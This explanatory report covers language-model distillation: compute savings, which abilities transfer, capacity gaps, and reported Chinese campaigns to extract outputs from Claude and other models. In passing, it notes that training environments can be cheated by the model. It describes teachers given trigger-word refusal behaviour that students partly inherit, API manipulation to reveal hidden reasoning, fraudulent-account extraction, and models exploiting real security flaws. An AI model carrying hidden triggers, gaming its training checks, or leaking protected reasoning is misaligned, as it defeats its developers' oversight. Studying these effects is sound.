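On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing power. Thinking Machines started with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family that had trained on 400,000 model-written solutions and solved 60% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more of the same training would take about 2 million solutions. On-policy distillation reached 70% with a ninth of the computing that training would need, or a thirtieth if the developer also had to generate the solutions. The Qwen team reported a similar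 saving over reinforcement learning. Their student model reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

In a third comparison, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the model it had started from. The distillation used 50 to 100 times less computing than the reinforcement learning. None of these figures includes the resources used to create the teacher, so they show how few resources a developer needs to copy a skill that some model already has.

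### Many teachers, mostly homemade

By 2026 on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training, though the teachers were mostly the developer's own models. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task tends to damage skills that a model learned from another, and *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi uses on-policy distillation to address this. Xiaomi fine-tunes one model, makes several copies, and uses reinforcement learning to turn each copy into a specialist in a field such as mathematics or software engineering. A student that starts from the same fine-tuned model then writes its own attempts, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each attempt token by token.

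In their test with three subjects, the student achieved 94% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of all three subjects achieved 88% and needed several times as many attempts. Xiaomi also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models whose developers have adopted it.

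Ma and colleagues then replaced their mathematics specialist with an outside model, a much larger Qwen model that was better at mathematics. The student scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME problems, compared with 65.3% under the specialist and 54.5% before any distillation. In a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, the student's score fell to 0.4%. The outside model assigned low probability to much of what the student wrote, so the student received mostly penalties and little guidance. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a teacher with higher test scores can fail if its reasoning patterns differ too much from the student's. The Thinking Machines student probably avoided this problem because it had first trained on a related model's solutions.

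A rival would struggle to use Claude or GPT as an on-policy teacher, because the teacher has to report probabilities for text that the student wrote, and closed APIs seldom offer this. A list of the five most likely tokens isn't enough, because the student's worst choices are the least likely to appear on it. Methods for reconstructing the complete probabilities take hundreds of calls per token, and a single training run needs scores for many millions of tokens. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can score a student's whole attempt in one pass. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes comparing the two models' probabilities across the entire vocabulary at every step, which makes the corrections more stable.

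Researchers are looking for substitutes that need only text. *SODA* describes a method that trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers that score like the teacher's. *EvoOPD* (2026) has the closed model read the student's attempts and write comments on what went wrong. These methods let the student learn from its own mistakes, but a general comment or a single score gives it less information than a grade for every token.

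### The dispute over reinforcement learning

How much a rival gains from a closed model depends partly on which stage of training the model can help with. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that distillation had become more valuable as reinforcement learning became more important. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which consist of tasks, a place to attempt them, and a way to check the results. Building these environments takes a lot of work. Thompson wrote that Chinese companies can instead "simply use frontier labs models as teachers".

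Lambert replied that summer in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that Chinese developers don't use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because grading by a model is messy and a grader like Anthropic's Fable would be too expensive. In his account, distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where it gives a model the beginnings of a skill. A developer moving into a new field such as research-level physics collects some problems, gets a frontier model to solve them, and trains its own model on the solutions, including the reasoning. Such datasets contain on the order of a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often the hardest part.

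Lambert says most of the work comes after that, when the developer generates and filters more data and then runs extensive reinforcement learning. The strongest model isn't necessarily the best teacher for the first step. Teams that build fully open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller one often works better.

The mechanics mostly support Lambert. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which the student must do itself. Token-by-token scoring needs probabilities that a closed API doesn't provide. That leaves grading and help with writing tasks. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria, so Thompson is right that this happens. But the DeepSeek operation involved about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers too few to have had much effect.

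Thompson's example also fits Lambert's account. He says Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to solve the "cold start problem" for reinforcement learning. A cold start is the fine-tuning that gives a model enough skill for reinforcement learning to begin working. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem. It will succeed at least once on fewer than 2% of the problems and learn almost nothing from the rest. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it will succeed at least once on about 81% of them.

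Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the resources that reinforcement learning needs, even though it is a separate step. Lambert expects distillation's contribution to shrink, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. That is a reasonable inference about performance scores, but a developer entering a new field may still depend on someone else's solutions to get started.

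## How much capability does distillation transfer in experiments?

Researchers who control both models can measure transfer directly by training a student on a teacher's outputs and comparing the student's test scores with the teacher's and with its own scores before the training. In 2023, the best-known study found that students learned little beyond the teacher's writing style, but results have changed a great deal since then.

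### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023 several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models came close to matching it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked these reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had posted most of these conversations online.

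About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better. The team then tested the imitation model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | After broad conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
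|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training on the broad conversations made both students worse on the test, and adding more conversations didn't help. Their scores for coding and general knowledge also stayed flat or fell. Training on the targeted examples, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger student and ChatGPT.

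The students had learned ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The imitation models also sounded authoritative, and raters without expert knowledge often missed their mistakes.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to bring out knowledge it gained in pre-training, so a small amount of imitation data can't make up for a weak base model. They added that their data collection methods were simple and that better ones might change the result.

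### Reasoning traces and stronger students

Two years later, both the students and the data were better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, then fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 samples generated with it, including reasoning traces. The students received no reinforcement learning. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the data came to around 4 billion tokens. That is about 27 times the largest amount in the 2023 study, but only about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model.

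The table compares the four Qwen students with R1 and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. MATH-500 has competition-style problems that are easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
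| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on GPQA. This fits Gudibande's view of fine-tuning. AIME uses school mathematics, which the Qwen models had already learned, and training on the traces taught them to work through a problem at length and check the result. GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and traces can't supply much of that.

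Guessing alone gets 25% on GPQA, so raw scores make the small students look closer to their teacher than they are. In points above 25%, the 32B student reached about 80% of its teacher's score, the 7B student about half and the 1.5B student about a fifth.

To test whether a student needs a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distilled data. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA, lower than the distilled 32B student on every test.

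Guo and colleagues describe this distillation as ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by R1, although a note in Epoch's essay states that it used R1's probabilities for each token. Fine-tuning on text makes the experiment more relevant to an outsider, who would need only the text. But the text included complete reasoning traces, which many closed models now hide.

### A public recipe

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to find out which data produce the best student models for reasoning. Each experiment changed one step of the process and fine-tuned the same Qwen 7B model on 31,600 examples. The team then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples, with Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher. The student's average over 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%.

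| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The team used none of these tests except GPQA until the recipe was final, so the large gains in mathematics and coding don't come from tuning the recipe to those tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions. None of the nine models compared scored above 12.7% on it, so it may be too hard to show progress in models of this size.

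Some of the findings would be convenient for a distiller. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the same tests. Discarding the teacher's wrong answers brought no significant improvement, so a distiller may not need a way to check the answers. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question did help, and that is easier than finding new questions.

Better data also produced a stronger student than reinforcement learning on top of worse data. Two other teams had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7B student, raising its average score from 42.9% to 52.9% in one case and 51.6% in the other. The OpenThoughts student scored higher than both with fine-tuning alone.

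Guha and colleagues also retested DeepSeek's 7B student. It scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, close to the 55.5% DeepSeek reported, but only 33.2% on GPQA, where DeepSeek reported 49.1%. On GPQA, the student's margin above guessing would be less than a fifth of R1's using the lower score, compared with half using DeepSeek's. Comparing a student's score from one report with a teacher's from another is risky because prompts and settings vary between laboratories.

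### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. For ordinary training it looks like this:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

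Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a similar formula for logit distillation. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and arrived at

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

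The student's loss $L_S$ is the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a gap. The last bracket shrinks the gap as the student gets more parameters ($N_S$) or trains on more tokens from the teacher ($D_S$). The factors in front of it compare $L_T$ with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on $L_T$.

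A better teacher has a lower $L_T$, which helps the student, but the factors in front of the bracket also grow, which widens the gap between the two models' losses. The student improves at first, but once the teacher is too far ahead of what the student could learn alone, the gap widens faster than $L_T$ falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in test scores. Its 1B-parameter student averaged 36% on reasoning tests after learning from a 7B teacher and 32% after learning from a 13B one.

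Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. Distillation is more efficient only below a certain amount of training, which grows with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Someone who distils a commercial model always meets the second condition, because another company has already paid to train the teacher.

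The law is less useful for estimating how good such a distiller's model would be. It predicts loss on ordinary web text, which is a poor guide to performance on olympiad problems, and it assumes access to the teacher's full probabilities.

### How much computing does distillation save?

In its essay, Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of a leading company's computing power can keep up with it. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI infers that distillation may let developers reach similar capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy and the conclusion a weak guess.

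Epoch's inference starts from the models distilled from R1. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training to match their GPQA scores, and several orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Epoch distrusts a saving that varies so much between two tests, so it looks for cases where a model keeps about 95% of the original model's performance across a broad range of tests.

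DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning gives another reason to set the MATH figure aside. The 32B model trained this way, without any teacher, reached 91.6% on MATH-500, only 2.7 points below the distilled one. Most of the apparent saving on that test therefore comes from learning to reason at length, which a model can also learn to do without distillation.

As evidence of broader savings, Epoch cites Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that it says outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests while using six times fewer training tokens. Epoch treats six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation because Olmo 3's training included more than distillation. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the 32B reasoning model only as "narrowing the gap" to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on six times fewer tokens. Because the model is still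 slightly behind Qwen, this result doesn't show a sixfold saving at equal performance.

A bigger problem with this comparison is that Alibaba also used distillation for smaller Qwen 3 models, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. If Qwen 3 32B was also trained with distillation, the comparison is between two distilled models, and the factor of six isn't an upper bound on what distillation saves over training without it.

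Epoch's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But similar votes also made the 2023 imitations look nearly as good as ChatGPT, and Epoch acknowledges that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some tests. A model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run, but how much cheaper it is to train also depends on how many tokens it trains on. OpenAI also has full access to its teacher models, which a rival lacks.

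Parameter counts can also mislead in the R1 case. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32B student is about a twentieth of R1's size, but it uses all of its parameters for every token, so it needs nearly as much computing per token as R1 does.

None of the examples measures the saving for a rival with API access or rules out a factor of ten. "Several-fold" is still a reasonable guess for a broadly capable model, because the large savings appear on narrow tests and shrink when the model has to do many things well. Epoch accepts that the savings can be much larger for a developer who wants only one narrow skill.

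### Which abilities transfer

Reasoning transfers much better than factual recall. In the clearest comparison, He and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 60 billion. One version learned from the text alone, while another learned half from the text and half from a 7B teacher's probabilities.

| Kind of test | Ordinary training | With the teacher |
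|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 40.4% | 57.8% |
| GSM-Plus, altered versions of such problems | 23.1% | 36.2% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense (average of six tests) | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Factual questions without answer options (average of three tests) | 30.3% | 29.0% |

The teacher usually gave one next token a high probability in mathematics, but did so much less often in general text. Suppose the correct next token is the name of an obscure town, and the teacher gives it a probability of 20% and the student 5%. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability up in proportion to the gap between 5% and 100%, which is 95 points. With half the weight on the teacher's prediction, which is only 15 points above the student's, the push falls to 55, the average of 95 and 15. If the teacher gave the correct token 95%, the push would be 92.5. By this stage the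 student had already learned most of the easy facts, so the ones it still lacked were mainly those where the teacher gave the correct token a low probability.

The loss in recall was small, and it disappeared after both versions went through the same post-training. When the team distilled a new model from the start of pre-training, a moderate amount of distillation improved recall. So distillation doesn't prevent a student from learning facts, but late in training it adds little to what the student would learn from ordinary text. This may not matter much to a rival, who can train on most of the same public text. In Gudibande's experiments, where the students learned only from ChatGPT's conversations, factual accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points.

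Coding ability also transfers well, at least for contest problems with automatic tests. The 32B student of R1 reached 87% of its teacher's score on LiveCodeBench. Smaller students lost more in coding than in mathematics. The 7B student, for example, kept 57% of the teacher's coding score but 70% of its AIME score. It is less clear whether the skill extends to large software projects. DeepSeek reported that R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, but left that test out of its comparison of the students.

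Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. GSM-Plus changes problems to catch models that have merely learned a pattern, and the distilled student kept 63% of its GSM8K score there, compared with 57% for the ordinary one. The OpenThoughts student solved many competition problems that were not used in designing its training recipe. But both results are for new problems in subjects that the training covered. The 2023 imitation models improved only on tests that closely resembled their training data.

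Training a student model on a teacher's answers to one kind of question can sometimes improve it at another. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and then had this teacher answer 3,000 unrelated questions. Training a student with 0.6 billion parameters on those answers raised its score on new ARC questions from 50.0% to 57.3%. When the student trained instead on answers the teacher gave before its science training, it scored 49.2%. Even lists of numbers from the science-trained teacher raised the score to 56.3%. The effect was much weaker in the Gemma models, which had less room to improve, and most of the results come from single training runs.

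Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances hardly transferred through text. The team trained other teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words, and they did so at least 99% of the time. Students trained on these teachers' answers refused about 1% of such requests. When the students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts instead, they refused between 19% and 85.5%. An API customer who collects only text is therefore likely to miss a behaviour that the prompts don't trigger, whether it's a hidden flaw or a useful response to an unusual problem.

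## Does the student have to be strong already, and can it overtake its teacher?

The evidence that a weak model can't absorb much from a very strong teacher comes mostly from very small models. It may not apply to larger ones, so distillation could also help companies that aren't already close behind the frontier. A student that only imitates its teacher can't become better than it, but developers seldom stop at imitation, so a rival that relies on distillation won't necessarily always trail.

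### What small students fail to learn

The capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in their scaling law also appears when students learn from written reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025). They compared long reasoning traces with short ones, and a teacher of 72 billion parameters with one of 3 billion. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

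| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and the two smallest learned more from the small teacher. Students with 7 billion or more learned more from long traces and from the large teacher. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the 3B student's score to 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the small models know too little about the subject to learn well from long traces, because a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with them than a general model of the same size.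 Busbridge and colleagues likewise describe the gap between teacher and student as a gap in learning capacity, which depends only partly on size.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiments of Li's team and added the students' scores before distillation, which the original comparison lacked. Most of the students had got worse, so the original results mainly show which data did less damage. The students' developer had already fine-tuned them, and training on a few thousand more solutions may have undone some of that, though Kajitsuka's team leaves the cause open. Li's team had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the hard ones that only the stronger teacher could solve.

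Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct solution. With a 14B and a 72B teacher, distillation helped consistently on 11 of the tasks, and eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared short and long traces, only two of ten tasks did. But where one teacher was much better at the task than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. Most of their advantage came from having more correct solutions to train on, not from better reasoning in those solutions. The test sets were small and most results come from single runs, so the count of eight is uncertain.

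None of this gives a frontier developer much protection against a large company. Kimi K3, the 2026 flagship of the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The capacity gap matters more to someone who wants frontier ability in a model that fits on a laptop. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

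### The best teacher is often not the strongest

Even a student large enough to learn from a strong teacher may do better with a weaker one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. But in experiments by Guha and colleagues, QwQ-32B's students scored about 2 points higher in coding and 2.6 in mathematics than DeepSeek-R1's students.

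A student's accuracy depends partly on how its teacher writes out solutions. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two 8B teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. Using the terser teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because that teacher skipped steps the student still needed.

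A developer can also train a model specifically to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) rewarded a 7B model for explanations that helped a student model understand a problem's solution. Students trained on these explanations did better than students trained on reasoning traces from models orders of magnitude larger. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) similarly adjusts the teacher to what the student can follow.

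A rival can't retrain Claude or GPT in this way, but it can select from their outputs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that shows the student part of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish it. The test needs only the student and the saved text, so a distiller could use it to pick suitable traces without querying the teacher again. Choosing data still takes experiments. Lambert writes that outputs from a particular teacher have often made students unexpectedly worse, and calls this kind of distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

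### What the distiller has to bring

Reinforcement learning after distillation also depends on the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning, without a teacher, on a 7B and a 16B model. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters. But size wasn't the only factor. A 7B Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

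Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in a June 2026 blog post that the big jumps in capability come from this stage and that people have oversold distillation. Zyphra distils too, because, Millidge says, models are a much cheaper source of worked solutions than human experts. If that supply stopped, a developer could have its own model make many attempts and train it on the successful ones, though this would take more computing. Millidge thinks the real bottlenecks are varied training environments that the model can't cheat and reliable ways to check its answers. API access to a stronger model doesn't supply these ready-made, although a strong model can help write them.

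All this takes chips, and CNAS wants to keep export controls on them partly because the controls limit the computing power Chinese companies have to "absorb distilled outputs". Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A criminal group could avoid most of this computing by starting from someone else's open model, but its results would then depend on how good that model was.

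### Why imitation has a ceiling

The argument that a student cannot overtake its teacher is based on the loss function. In logit distillation, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student would only match its teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general claim that distillation "imposes a performance ceiling on the student".

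DeepSeek's experiments fit this rule, since all six students of R1 scored below it on every test. But the students were also smaller and trained without reinforcement learning, so they were unlikely to surpass R1. DeepSeek's 32B model gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone, so DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve a smaller model. It added that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

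R1's history supports the second half of that conclusion. Reinforcement learning took its predecessor, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME without any worked solutions to imitate. Distillation then passed much of that ability on to smaller models, but someone had to develop it first.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher even when the two are the same size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a new network of the same design to predict both the correct labels and the first network's probabilities. The students made fewer errors than their teachers, and repeating the process helped further, though by less each time.

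One explanation is that the teacher's confidence indicates how much weight each example should get. If the teacher gives a blurred photo's official label a probability of only 40%, training pushes the student less strongly toward that label. The student also had the correct labels, so it wasn't limited to imitating the teacher. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) deliberately uses those labels, gradually moving the training target from the teacher's predictions to the true labels. The gains have limits. Furlanello's team got further improvements by averaging several generations of students, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging networks trained independently from scratch worked better.

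Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, is a closer parallel to a rival's model. It learned largely from synthetic data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares Phi-4 with GPT-4o.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 82.6% | 90.6% |
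| IFEval, following exact instructions | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 beat its teacher on only two of the 13 tests in the full comparison. Its lead in mathematics is probably real, since it also outscored much larger models on school mathematics competitions held after Microsoft had collected its training data. So a student can overtake its teacher in the subjects its developer cares about while staying far behind in others.

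### How overtaking works

Part of the explanation is that a distiller can train on better answers than the teacher usually gives. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. When it attempts each problem 64 times, its most common answer is right 86.7% of the time, and at least one answer is right on 90% of the problems. A distiller with a way to check answers could therefore collect correct solutions to more problems than R1 reliably solves. For Phi-4, Abdin's team used majority votes to choose answers, discarded questions that were too easy or too confusing, ran generated code to test it, and had models criticise and revise their own answers. Guha's team found, however, that filtering doesn't always help.

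Learning from several teachers also helps a student overtake them. Suppose one teacher scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in coding, and another scores 60% in mathematics and 90% in coding. Both average 75%. A student that reaches nine tenths of the better score in each subject gets 81% in both, so its average is higher than either teacher's, although it doesn't match the better teacher in either subject. A rival can try to achieve this by buying answers from several American companies.

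Reinforcement learning more directly removes the limit set by the teacher's ability, because the reward depends on whether a solution works, not on whether the teacher would have written it. Millidge points out that American companies also "distill" from the human experts they pay to write down their reasoning. If students could never surpass their teachers, those companies' models could never surpass the experts.

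*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes a White House memorandum's claim that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". GLM 5.1, a model from Zhipu AI, had allegedly learned from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, yet it did better than Opus on ten tests that required a model to find and exploit real security flaws, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The flaws weren't public, so neither model could have memorised them.

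This is good evidence that GLM 5.1 was strong at hacking, but weaker evidence that a student beat its teacher. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much GLM learned from Opus, and ten scenarios is a small sample. If Opus's safety training made it refuse some tasks, its scores would also understate its ability. Lebovic adds that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both available by then, outperformed GLM.

### Can a distiller leapfrog the leader?

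Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have been K3's teacher. A student can overtake its teacher and still be behind if the leader has released a better model in the meantime.

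According to Epoch AI, copying the leader's methods and training on its outputs mainly help a company with less computing power catch up, while only its own innovations can put it ahead. But catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Suppose the leader improves by 12 points a year on some scale. A rival learns from a model that is six months old and loses 2 points in the transfer, so it ends up 8 points behind. If its own research then adds 10 points that distillation didn't already provide, it moves ahead by 2. If it had started 20 points behind, the same research would have left it 10 points behind.

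Distillation can also free resources for that research. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the team used millions of GPU hours to make synthetic data, and he calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". When an American company's servers generate the data instead, a Chinese developer can use its own chips for something else. So although distillation can't leapfrog the teacher by itself, a company that uses it may still do so. Lambert says that claiming Chinese models could never pass American ones because they rely on distillation is like saying Claude Sonnet could never beat the larger Claude Opus. At one point Sonnet did, and Lambert credits much of that to good distillation from Opus.

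The leader can distil too, including from models it hasn't released. Epoch doubts that a rival's savings from distillation can make up for having only a tenth of the leader's computing power.

CNAS worries that the timing makes distillation more dangerous, because it expects AI systems to speed up AI research soon. It fears that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil will give them lasting gains just before that happens. MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A distilled model good enough to do research could then produce innovations that its developer couldn't get through distillation.

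Epoch had pointed out two months earlier that automated research also favours whoever has more chips. Even if the student were as good a researcher as its teacher, a company with a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, and it would have fewer chips left for the experiments those copies proposed. Epoch concludes that the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in computing stayed the same. That is a strong reason to doubt that a company could win such a race through distillation alone. But a rival doesn't have to lead the field to have a model with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a bank's computers.

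## What have rivals extracted, and how much of their progress does it explain?

American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese rivals of collecting answers from American models on an enormous scale. There is fairly good evidence that this happened, but little evidence about how much it helped. US officials have drawn much bolder conclusions about how much it helped than outside researchers such as Toner and Lambert.

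### What the American companies reported

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had manipulated its API to reveal hidden reasoning traces and had trained on them. OpenAI complained to Congress in a letter in February 2026. According to CNAS, OpenAI has seen Chinese distillers change their methods as it added protections, and calls their operation a "maturing ecosystem". Google's threat-intelligence team reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, but did not name a culprit.

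On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
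| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

("Agentic" work is work in which a model carries out a long task by itself, running programs and using other tools as it goes.)

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, it matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently valued the newest model's answers more.

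Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, more than the other three companies' combined.

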